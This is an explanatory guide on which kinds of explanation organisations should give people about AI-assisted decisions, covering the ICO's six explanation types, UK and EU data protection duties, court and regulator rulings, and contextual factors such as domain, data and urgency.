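# Choosing which kinds of explanation to give people about AI decisions

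## The six kinds of explanation and the guidance that defined them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to help staff make them, such as who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which patient a doctor sees first. The person the decision is about, the *decision recipient*, often wants an explanation. But a request for an explanation can mean several things, and an organisation can answer one of them truthfully without giving the person information they can use. In May 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. In this guidance, they distinguished six types of explanation and asked organisations to work out which ones matter most to the people they make decisions about.

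Suppose a woman applies on her bank's website for £8,000 to replace her car. A scoring system rates her application, and within a minute the bank refuses it. She might ask the bank:

- Why did you turn me down? (rationale)
- Who answers for this, and which human being can look at it again? (responsibility)
- What did you know about me, and where did you get it? (data)
- Would a man with my finances have got the loan? (fairness)
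- How often does this system get people wrong? (safety and performance)
- What happens to me now, and did anyone think about that before you switched the system on? (impact)

A full answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another. Suppose the bank tells her that she missed three card payments, but it was a stranger with a similar name who missed them. She knows the bank's reasons, but she still needs to know where it got its data and who can correct the mistake.

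### What each type contains

The definitions come from the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a chapter in the first part of the guidance. A **rationale explanation** gives the reasons that led to the decision, in plain language. The applicant needs these reasons to contest the refusal. If they seem sound, she can use them to change her behaviour before she applies again. To produce the explanation, the bank has to find out which features of her application affected her score, put that into everyday words, and show how a statistical result applies to her in particular. The last step is easy to skip, but "People with short credit histories default more often" only describes a group, so the bank still has to explain how it applies to someone who, say, moved to the country last year.

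A **responsibility explanation** covers who built the system, who runs it and who is accountable for it, including any outside supplier, and whom to contact for a human review. The ICO wants the organisation to say how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will present the new decision. The bank can name a role or team instead of an individual employee. The other types of explanation are much less useful without this one, because an applicant who finds an error needs someone to report it to.

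In a **data explanation**, the organisation tells the person what data it used in the decision and how, and what data it used to train and test the system. The applicant can then object that an entry is wrong or irrelevant, or that the bank ignored something that matters. Information about the training data mainly serves to reassure her, though it can also give her grounds for doubt. Sometimes the system's output needs explaining too. The ICO points out that a fraud detection system may place a customer at some measured "distance" from other customers based on past transactions, and few customers could guess what that means.

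A **fairness explanation** describes what the organisation did to prevent bias and whether it treated the person equitably. The ICO looks for unfairness in four places: the dataset, which may not represent the people affected; the design, where developers choose what to predict and which variables to use; the outcomes, which developers measure against a formal definition of fairness that they must choose and justify; and the use of the system by staff, who may rely on it too heavily or ignore it. The person can take the explanation as a reason for trust or as evidence for a complaint.

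Fairness is probably the hardest of the six to explain for a single case. One method the ICO suggests is checking whether a person with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. If the bank changes only the ethnicity or gender field, it learns little, because other fields (a postcode, a school, a job title) can carry the same information. In the same chapter, the ICO warns developers to look for such hidden proxies, so a bank that follows all the advice should not rely on the one-field check alone.

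The **safety and performance explanation** covers what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust, and how well the system works. It is mainly meant to reassure people, but it also lets them contest a decision on the ground that the system may be wrong about them, and lets people with technical expertise judge whether the model suits the job. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, but expects it to provide test results and state their uncertainty clearly.

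In this part of the guidance, the ICO mistakenly offers maximising precision as a way to reduce false negatives, an example that could do harm if copied. Precision is the share of a system's positive results that are correct, so raising it cuts false positives. A hospital worried about missed cancers needs high *sensitivity*, the share of real cancers that the system detects. Tuning for precision will often cause more missed cancers.

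Finally, an **impact explanation** tells people how the organisation considered the system's effects on them and on society, and how it monitors those effects. The ICO sees it mainly as a way to give people some control over whether they take part, so it often makes sense to give it before a decision. It can also reassure them. After a refusal, the applicant is more narrowly interested in how the refusal affects her and what she could do about it.

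The types overlap. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, appears in the guidance under impact because it shows people how different conduct would have led to a better result, but it works just as well as a form of rationale. The quality of the training data comes up under both data and fairness. These overlaps matter little in practice, and the list is best treated as a set of prompts. The ICO says in its *Summary of the tasks to undertake* that organisations may drop types that are irrelevant to them, add others or draw up their own list.

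The ICO lists contesting a decision as a headline purpose of every type of explanation except impact, where it mentions contesting only in passing. Four of the six types (data, fairness, safety and performance, impact) also have reassurance or trust as a purpose. Contesting and reassurance can conflict. A paragraph about careful testing may well reassure an applicant who had good grounds to complain, so the bank has an obvious interest in writing that paragraph first.

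### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

Each type comes in two forms. A *process-based explanation* describes how people designed the system and how they govern it. An *outcome-based explanation* describes a particular decision and how the organisation reached it. The ICO bases this split on what it considers the main aim of explaining, which is to justify a result to the person whose interests it affects. To do that, an organisation has to show that everyone involved in building and deploying the system acted responsibly, and make the reasoning behind the result clear.

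The bank in the example might write sentences like these:

| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "We chose a scoring model that lets our staff trace any score back to the entries behind it." | "We refused you mainly because your existing repayments take up more than half of your income." |
| Responsibility | "An outside company built the system, our credit risk team runs it, and our head of lending answers for it." | "To ask for a person to review this refusal, contact the lending review team, who will reply within ten working days." |
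| Data | "We trained the system on loans that we made between 2018 and 2023." | "We used the income you entered, your account history with us and a credit report of 3 November." |
| Fairness | "Every three months we compare refusal rates and error rates for men and women and for different age groups." | "Men whose finances resembled yours received the same decision." |
| Safety and performance | "In tests on past loans, the system correctly predicted repayment or default in 87 cases out of 100." | "The system was working normally when it scored you, but your score was close to the cut-off, where mistakes are more common." |
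| Impact | "Before we introduced the system, we studied whether refusals would push people towards more expensive credit." | "This refusal does not affect your current account, and you can apply again after three months." |

Responsibility explanations do not fit well into the division between process and outcome. The ICO concedes that they are strictly all about process, because they concern governance. The information listed under outcome is about what the applicant can do next. Where a member of staff makes the final decision with the system's help, the organisation has to explain how and why that person reached the judgement, not just give the score.

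Outcome-based explanations take much more work than process-based ones. The bank can write its process-based explanations once, publish them before anyone applies, and revise them when the system changes. It needs a new outcome-based explanation for every applicant, and it can produce one only if the system provides the necessary information. A bank that has bought a model whose workings nobody can inspect may be able to say a great deal about how it tests the model but almost nothing about why it refused this particular woman.

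### Choosing types before building or buying the system

Because of that problem, under the ICO's *Task 1* an organisation should consider which explanation types it needs before it starts to design or procure a system. The ICO calls this "explanation-by-design". The guidance came out of Project ExplAIn, a collaboration between the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute that drew partly on research with members of the public. Its three parts cover the basics, including the six explanation types; explaining AI in practice; and what explaining AI means for an organisation's roles, policies and documents. The second part has six tasks, which are selecting explanation types, collecting data, building the system, translating its results, training the staff who use them, and presenting the explanation. An organisation need not take the tasks strictly in that order.

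Task 1 has these steps:

1. Get to know the six types.
2. Prioritise rationale and responsibility, and set up and document the processes that will make both available.
3. Consider the sector and the use case, including any standards for explanations that already exist there and what people have come to expect.
4. Consider the potential impact of the system, which affects both the choice of further types and how comprehensive the explanation should be.
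5. Choose the other types that suit the case, and record the choice and the reasons for it.
6. Make those other types available to the people subject to the decisions.

The ICO admits that ranking explanation types is "not an exact science". Some decision recipients will want a different explanation from the one that suits most people, so an organisation should keep the types it ranked lower. It may also need them for its own audits. The ICO adds that organisations should talk to the colleagues who design, buy, test and deploy the system and, "if possible", to customers. That is weak advice on consulting customers, since theirs are the questions the organisation is trying to predict. A bank could meet every requirement of Task 1 by consulting only its own data scientists.

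The guidance uses five *contextual factors* to rank the types of explanation and decide how to deliver them. Domain is the sector or setting where the organisation uses the system. Impact is the effect the decision can have on the person and society. Data is the kind of information that goes into the system, which affects what a person could dispute or change. Urgency is how soon the person needs to receive the decision or act on it. Audience is who will receive the explanation, how much they already know and whether they are vulnerable.

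In the ICO's guidance, the audience for an explanation can include the person affected by a decision, staff who must pass the explanation on to that person, and auditors or outside reviewers who check the system. The same six types serve all of them, at different levels of detail.

### Two meanings of "priority"

The guidance uses "priority" in two senses, and its advice will seem contradictory to a reader who misses this. In Task 1, an organisation prioritises rationale and responsibility by documenting them first, which means arranging its records, its model and its lines of accountability so that the information exists. In the summary of the tasks, priority refers to what the person sees first. The ICO says there that priority explanations can go in the first layer of a *layered explanation*, which shows the most important types at once and keeps the rest a step or more away.

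An organisation may leave rationale and responsibility out of the first layer, even though the two passages together seem to imply that every first layer should contain them. The ICO makes this clear in a short note to Task 1, where it still recommends including both somewhere in the explanation where practical. So a hospital could document the rationale and responsibility for a scan-reading system before anything else and still open its leaflet for patients with how reliable the system is.

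The two orders differ because what to document first depends on what an organisation cannot recover later, while what to show first depends on what this person needs to know or do now. Traceable reasons and clear lines of responsibility are very hard to add to a finished system. The terms "documented first" and "shown first" are clearer than "priority" and make it easier for a team to notice when it has settled only one of the two questions.

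### The standing of the guidance in December 2026

The 2020 guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. An organisation can sort its explanations differently without breaking the law, as long as it gives people the information that data protection law requires.

That law has changed since 2020. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new rules on *automated decision-making* (ADM), which in UK data protection law means taking a decision with legal or similarly significant effects without meaningful human involvement. Because of the Act, the ICO has marked the guidance as under review and subject to change, but has not withdrawn it. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator's call for evidence of 8 October still listed the guidance among the existing work the regulator was building on.

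On 30 September 2026, a new Information Commission, run by a board, replaced the ICO and took on the same role and powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The new body still uses the initials ICO in its publications.

The ICO is preparing new guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) but had not published the final version by mid-November 2026. It consulted on a draft from 31 March to 29 May. In August the law firm Arnold & Porter expected the final version that summer, in *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), while the list of guidance in development on the ICO's *Technology* page gave the date as "Winter 2026". The later date looks right, because the ICO's most recent statement, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) on 13 November,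 still described its AI and ADM guidance products as "forthcoming". The final version is unlikely to replace the 2020 guidance entirely. The ICO said in its consultation notice (2026) that the draft concentrates on the provisions specific to ADM, whereas the six types also apply to decisions that people make with the help of AI.

A statutory code will carry more weight. Ministers made a statutory instrument, SI 2026/425, on 16 April 2026, and it came into force on 12 May. It requires the regulator to prepare a code of practice on the use of personal data in developing and using AI and automated decision-making, including guidance on children's data, as Digital Watch reported in *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The instrument places no new duties on businesses. Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027, and in *AdTech 3.0* the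 ICO was still describing work that would inform the code.

Such a code can have legal effect without being binding. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) quotes an April letter to a parliamentary committee in which Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, called ICO codes "authoritative, non-binding guidance". Lawyers at Arnold & Porter instead contrast the code with non-binding guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings and the regulator will have to have regard to it in enforcement. A bank will not break the law merely by departing from the code, but it will have to satisfy a regulator, and perhaps a judge, who will use the code as a starting point.

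It is mostly unknown what the code will say about explanations. The regulator's draft ADM guidance will inform parts of it, according to the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). The minister's letter, as quoted by Beyond the Vote, shows that the government deliberately drafted the instrument at a high level to leave the content to the regulator. The regulator can therefore keep, rename or drop the six types. An organisation choosing explanations now would do well to record what the people receiving its decisions need to know and why, since that record will still be useful if the types change.

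## What the law already requires to be explained

Data protection law makes some explanations compulsory for an organisation that uses AI to decide about people, so the organisation should identify those before choosing among the rest. For significant decisions that a machine makes alone, the general rules in the UK and the EU require rationale, data and impact explanations, plus the part of a responsibility explanation that tells people how to challenge the result. They require very little on fairness or on safety and performance. Most of these duties no longer apply once a person takes a real part in the decision.

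### When the UK rules apply

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) contain the UK rules on automated decision-making. They replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026 (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). The old article banned significant automated decisions, with a few exceptions. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they put safeguards in place, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026), on the legal blog Inside Privacy, quotes the ICO describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". This change makes explanations more important, because people who do not know how a decision was made have little chance of challenging it.

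The articles leave a lot unspecified, so organisations depend heavily on how the ICO interprets them. Its current interpretation is in the draft guidance of 31 March 2026, which may still change. In the introduction to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO warns that organisations remain responsible for complying with any other laws that apply.

The rules apply only to automated decision-making in the legal sense. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what that covers. A lettings platform that assesses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour makes a decision, but a payment system that rejects a type of card the business chose not to accept does not, because a human set the rule.

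Refusing an online credit application and awarding or withholding a state benefit are significant decisions, but recommending a film usually is not. The same kind of decision can matter a lot to some people and hardly at all to others. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can tell these people apart.

Organisations will probably argue most about the human involvement part of the definition. For a decision to fall outside the rules, a person should review it before it takes effect, with the authority to change it, enough training to understand the system's limits, and access to the relevant data. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough, and neither is designing the system or entering the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a manager who looks at automated clocking-in records and then decides to warn an employee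 about lateness has made a decision outside the rules. The rules do apply to a bank that sets credit limits automatically and looks at a case only if the customer challenges it.

This threshold strongly affects the choice of explanation types. If the bank's system refuses the £8,000 car loan by itself, the bank has to explain the refusal under Article 22C. If a trained lending officer studies the score and the application and then refuses, Article 22C does not apply, even though the refusal leaves the applicant just as puzzled. The bank must still give her ordinary privacy information, such as why it uses her data, how long it keeps it and who else receives it, but it has much more freedom over what else to explain.

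### The three moments when information is due in the UK

The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) lists three points at which an organisation has to tell people about its automated decisions: when it collects their data, when they ask for their data, and when it makes a decision.

When an organisation collects a person's data, it must tell them that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for them. If it gets the data from another source, it must do this within a reasonable period of at most a month. These explanations come before any decision, so they are process-based. They cover rationale and impact, plus the basic data explanation found in any privacy notice.

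The ICO's example is an online retailer that uses a system to decide whether to offer customers credit. When customers sign up, the retailer tells them that it will analyse their past behaviour and account transactions and run a soft credit check. It also links to more detail. Later, as they shop, it shows them short notices about how it will use a particular purchase to calculate their credit terms.

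People can ask for the same information later, under the right of access. The reply should also cover automated decisions the organisation has already made about them, so a request can produce an outcome-based explanation too. They can also get the personal data itself, and the ICO recommends giving secure online access to it where possible, partly so that people can check it for mistakes. Seeing the data may be the most useful right for an applicant whose bank has confused her with someone who missed three card payments.

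When the organisation makes the decision, Article 22C requires it to give the person information about that decision without waiting for a request. The organisation also has to let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

At each of these points, the ICO wants plain language and warns against technical accounts of algorithms or code. Organisations have to explain decisions about children in a way that suits the child's age.

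### What counts as "information about decisions"

Article 22C requires "information about decisions" but does not list what that information should contain. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets the phrase as information about the actual outcome for the person, and rules out simply repeating the privacy notice. It says organisations "must" provide some of this information and "should" provide the rest.

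The organisation must:

- explain how it reached the decision, with a concise rationale for this person's case;
- state the actual impact of the decision;
- explain how the person can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

It should also say:

- which factors contributed;
- whether it used profiling, which means analysing personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone;
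- whether data from another organisation influenced the decision.

The compulsory items are outcome-based forms of the rationale, impact and responsibility explanations. The ICO covers data mainly through its recommendations, which seems too weak. The applicant blamed for a stranger's missed payments most needs to hear that the bank relied on a credit agency's records. A bank that treated "should" as optional could leave her to find this out through a separate access request. It is also hard to see how anyone could explain a decision without naming the factors behind it. In its own loan example, the ICO goes further than its list and suggests that an applicant might need to know what data the system processed and what period the data covered. An organisation would be wise to treat all three recommendations as compulsory.

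The required responsibility explanation is narrower than the one in the 2020 guidance. The organisation has to tell the person how to challenge the decision, preferably when it gives them the decision, but the ICO does not require it to say who built the system or which manager is responsible for it. The review has to be genuine. The reviewer should have all the data the system used, consider any new evidence from the person, and have the power to change the outcome. The organisation has a month to act on a challenge, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several.

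The ICO also says organisations must understand the rules or factors behind their decisions well enough to explain them. It recommends systems that can produce an audit trail of the key decision points. Organisations therefore have a legal reason to document the rationale first, as the 2020 guidance advises.

### EU law and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still bans organisations from making significant decisions about a person by automated means alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

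Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, does not mention a right to an explanation. Articles 13 and 14, on collecting data, and Article 15, on requests for access, contain the duties to inform people. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase vague enough to cover anything from a one-line summary to the source code.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled part of the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". However, the score it sent her suggested that her credit standing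 was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly. The company provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had the job of enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK went back to court. The judges there appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should give her at least:

- the personal data behind each factor;
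- the mathematical formula;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation, but its idea of one was quite different from the expert's. A company has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. CK also had a right to know why her actual profile differed from the score the company had sent her. The words "actually applied" therefore seem to exclude a plausible explanation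 that does not match what the system did.

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU did not say that one is always enough. It was discussing the kind of profiling in CK's case, and it left the finding to the Austrian court. Even an accurate counterfactual can fail to reveal a mistake in the data. If a lender tells someone that €200 more in monthly income would have been enough, that person will not learn that the lender had the wrong income on file. The CJEU dealt with the accuracy of the data separately, under the person's right to see the data itself.

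National courts have begun ordering companies to explain their scores. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information, according to Rijo. In November 2025 a German court told the credit agency Schufa to explain individual score calculations, as the trade publication PPC Land reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

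One company turned CK down, but a different company owed her the explanation. The CJEU had already held in 2023, in a case about Schufa, that a credit score is an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. People refused credit in the EU may therefore have to deal with both a lender and a scoring company. To be useful, a lender's responsibility explanation should name the scoring company, because applicants cannot question a company they have never heard of.

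### General and personal explanations

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidelines on what this right means in practice. The AP planned to issue the final version later that year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, its workshop notice for the CPDP privacy conference.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) distinguishes general explanations from personal ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Organisations always have to provide a general explanation, usually before they make a decision. It describes the process, the categories of data they may use and the overall weight of the factors. A personal explanation, which they provide on request, covers the data used in the specific decision, the weight of each factor,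 any intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data relate to the result.

The UK rules (as the ICO reads them) are stricter about when a decision must be explained than the EU rules (as the AP reads them), even though the UK has otherwise made automated decisions easier. A British lender has to explain a particular refusal without being asked, whereas a Dutch lender can wait for the applicant to ask, which many won't do. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know about their right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

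The AP also suggests giving the explanation in two layers. The first contains the decision, its importance and consequences, the person's rights and the personal data that mattered most. The second layer, a click away, explains more fully how the algorithm reached the result, as Hogan Lovells notes.

The AP cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. According to PPC Land, the AP also gives an example of a letter to avoid, which tells a loan applicant that they "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the size of the requested loan had the most influence on the refusal.

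### Trade secrets and models that nobody can explain

Companies sometimes argue that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. The same applies if the information contains other people's personal data. The CJEU also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

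In its draft, the AP applies similar reasoning to companies that fear people will game their systems. The company has to identify a concrete risk and tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why. It must still explain as much as it can, and cannot refuse altogether.

According to PPC Land, the AP thinks no current technique can explain the most opaque models well enough for automated decisions. Before using such a model, an organisation has to work out whether it will be able to explain it. Even for less opaque models, the AP warns that the usual techniques, which estimate the weight of each factor or generate counterfactuals, may need additional information alongside them.

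In the AP's view, asking a large language model to explain itself is not a solution. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 can add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

These legal requirements limit the trade-offs an organisation can make between types of explanation. For example, when a bank's model alone makes a significant decision about an applicant, the bank must explain the reasons for it, even if the model is opaque. The bank may also share test results showing that the model is accurate, but it can't offer them in place of reasons.

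### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 because its systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The decision is mainly about the lack of human involvement, but the AP also found that Uber "did not sufficiently inform drivers about automatic decision ...". This finding appears in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The summary lists Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data, among the legal grounds.

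The Uber case shows other organisations that regulators will punish poor advance information, but the summary does not specify what Uber should have told its drivers. PPC Land points out that there is also no published breakdown of how much of the fine relates to information. Uber has appealed.

An earlier fine is better evidence that a company can be fined for missing information alone. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Uber is contesting that fine too.

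The EU rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it would set conditions for automated decisions instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. In August 2026 PPC Land still described the text as in flux.

### The AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act can give a right to an explanation to some people whom Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. Under Article 86 of the version adopted in 2024, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final decision. This is a rationale explanation, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights,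 and other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The Commission has since proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on that date.

California's privacy regulator has written separate rules on what it calls automated decisionmaking technology. According to Rijo, it finalised them in July 2025 and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. An organisation with customers in California should check its explanations against those rules too. Other governments have more specific requirements. For example, US lenders must send notices when they refuse credit, and Canada's federal government sets duties that vary with a system's impact.

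### What the organisation can still choose

Neither the UK GDPR, the EU GDPR nor Article 86 gives people a general right to know how often a system makes mistakes, whether it makes more mistakes about people like them, or what the organisation did to prevent bias. Organisations must still treat people fairly and obey equality law, and they may well need this evidence for their own checks. For example, the ICO wants them to monitor how often human reviewers overturn the system's decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault, but it does not require them to give applicants the figures.

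A rationale explanation can sometimes expose unfairness without a separate fairness explanation. According to PPC Land, the AP's draft describes a man in Finland whom an automated system had refused a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The explanation revealed this presumably because the system used sex and language directly. If it had relied on a proxy such as his postcode, the lender could have given that as the reason, and he might never have noticed the pattern without figures comparing different groups.

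CK's case shows how hard it can be to get such comparisons. The expert wanted a list of other people's scores, which could have helped CK see whether the company treated her like everyone else. The CJEU gave her no automatic right to the list, because an authority or court has to decide what she can see when other people's data are involved.

A system's safety and performance are even harder for a person to work out alone. An applicant can read a clear account of why she was refused and still not know whether the system is wrong about one applicant in a hundred or one in five.

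The law also requires only part of the compulsory types of explanation. The data explanation must cover the person's own data, but the rules do not specifically require it to cover the data used to train the system. The impact explanation covers the consequences for that person and can leave out the effects on society. An organisation that does only the legal minimum can therefore avoid disclosing poor test results and a badly chosen training set. Whether it should disclose more depends on the case.

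The table shows what each rule requires for a significant decision. The first three columns of duties cover decisions that a system makes alone, and the last also covers decisions that people make with a system's help.

| Explanation type | When collecting data (UK and EU GDPR, Articles 13 and 14) | On request (UK and EU GDPR, Article 15) | With the decision (UK GDPR, Article 22C, in the ICO's draft) | On request (EU AI Act, Article 86, 2024 text) |
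|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The logic involved, in general terms | The logic involved; in the EU, the procedure and principles actually applied | How and why the organisation reached this decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Responsibility | The organisation's identity and contact details | Nothing specific about who runs the system | How to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Not required |
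| Data | Why the organisation uses the data, how long it keeps them and who receives them | The person's own data | Recommended: whether another organisation's data influenced the decision | Only as part of the main elements |
| Fairness | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Safety and performance | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
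| Impact | Significance and likely consequences for the person | Significance and likely consequences for the person | Actual impact on the person | Not required |

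## Choosing explanation types from the sector and the use case

The law leaves organisations to decide what to tell people about fairness, safety and performance, training data and effects on society. When staff make the decision with a system's help, the organisation can choose almost everything it explains. A team ranking the types can start from the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?*, which describes five factors that the regulator identified mainly through research with the public. Impact on the person affects both the choice of types and the amount of detail. The other four (domain, data, urgency and audience) mostly affect the choice of types.

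### Domain

A team should ask what tends to go wrong in its sector and what people there already expect to hear. In a safety-critical setting such as medicine, a mistake can injure someone, so people will want a safety and performance explanation. In criminal justice, where biased decisions are a serious concern, they are more likely to want a fairness explanation. The ICO doubts that online shoppers want much detail about how well a recommendation system performs, but it still expects the shop to explain the basic reasons for its recommendations and who is responsible.

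People also judge an explanation by what is normal in the sector. A mortgage applicant expects to hear about income, debts and deposit, because lenders usually talk about those. In Task 1, the ICO suggests researching the explanations that people in the sector have received before. A lender could easily do this by collecting a dozen refusal letters from before it used AI and checking whether its new letters give applicants less information.

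### How much the sector decides

Uses of AI within one sector can differ more than sectors do, so the ICO goes too far in calling domain "perhaps the most crucial determiner" of which explanations to prioritise.

A hospital might use two AI systems. One predicts which patients will forget an appointment and texts them an extra reminder. The other ranks patients for critical-care beds. Someone who gets the text may want to know who has their number and how to stop the messages, as a shop's customer might when getting delivery updates. The family of a patient waiting for a bed will want to know how reliable the ranking is, whether it disadvantages older or disabled people, and which doctor can overrule it.

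The same system can need different explanations as its use changes. Suppose the hospital starts double-booking the slots of patients it expects to miss their appointments. People with insecure jobs or no car probably miss more appointments, so they will more often find the clinic crowded when they do come. Explaining whether the system is fair now matters a great deal, although the sector and the model are the same.

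The ICO contrasts a system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer with one that sorts patients in critical care, and concludes that the retailer has much less to explain. That's true, but the systems differ in stakes as well as sector, so the comparison can't show which is the reason.

Another of the ICO's examples counts against the sector claim. Advertising is normally a low-stakes use of AI, but the ICO points out that an advertiser might target adverts for leadership roles at men, which makes fairness and the impact on society important. A team could reasonably classify this system as advertising or as recruitment, and would choose different explanations depending on which it picked. Women who never see the advert don't know to ask for an explanation, and a fairness explanation shown only to those who receive it would miss them, so the company should publish how it distributes job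 adverts between men and women.

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, offer some evidence that context affects which explanations people prefer. They asked 698 US adults to each imagine one of six decisions about a loan, a medical risk, a journey or a film, and to rank six ways of explaining it. Overall, people liked a complete list of causes best. But after a loan refusal, they preferred to hear what would have changed the result, or how they differed from someone who got a loan. After bad medical news, they ranked a comparison with a person at lower risk about as highly as the complete list.

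These results don't isolate the effect of the sector, because the scenarios also differed in stakes, urgency, the expertise needed and whether the news was good. All six options were forms of rationale, so the results also can't show whether a patient would prefer reasons or safety figures.

The sector is still the best place to start. A team can quickly look up the sector's legal rules, professional standards and known harms, then use the details of the case to rank the explanation types. The ICO's procedure is closer to this approach than its remark about domain suggests, since Task 1 pairs the sector with the use case. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists the decision, the person, the application, the type of data and the setting, without putting any first.

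### Data

The type of data affects what people are likely to dispute. The ICO distinguishes *social data*, such as demographic details and records of behaviour, from *biophysical data*, such as scans and genetic tests. People often question whether social data is relevant, where it came from and whether it is a fair basis for a decision, so the data and fairness explanations matter more when it is used. With biophysical data, they may only want to know what the result means for them and whether they can rely on it, which calls for the impact explanation and the safety and performance explanation.

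A team should also ask whether the person could change the data. A bank customer who learns that her spending counted against her can spend differently before she applies again, so a rationale explanation is useful. The ICO suggests that people are less likely to disagree with a result based on something fixed, such as their genes.

This advice doesn't fully separate the kind of data from whether a person can change it. Many people can lower their blood pressure, which is biophysical data, but nobody can change their country of birth, which is social data. If a system relies on social data that people can't change, a rationale explanation doesn't show them anything they could do differently. Their main recourse is to argue that the organisation shouldn't use the data at all, so a fairness explanation should rank higher.

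Fixed biophysical data can be wrong too. A laboratory can mix up two samples, and a model trained mostly on people of European ancestry may be less reliable for everyone else. So patients still need to know which test the hospital used and how to get it repeated.

### Urgency

The ICO recommends impact explanations and safety and performance explanations when people have little time, because they will want to know what happens next and whether the system is reliable. To apply this, a team needs to work out how soon the person must act and what they could do in that time.

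For urgent decisions, the case for an impact explanation is strong, but the case for a safety and performance explanation depends on whether the person has a choice. A patient deciding within the hour whether to have an operation can use the error rate of the system that recommended it. A driver whose card has just stopped working at a petrol station needs a phone number instead, which belongs to the responsibility explanation. The ICO doesn't mention that type under urgency, which is probably the most serious gap in its advice on the four factors.

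Short reasons can still help someone in a hurry. In one of Ahn and colleagues' scenarios, an app predicted that a journey would take 20 minutes longer than usual. People rated a brief comparison with a normal day (it snowed last night, and usually it doesn't) about as highly as the full list of causes.

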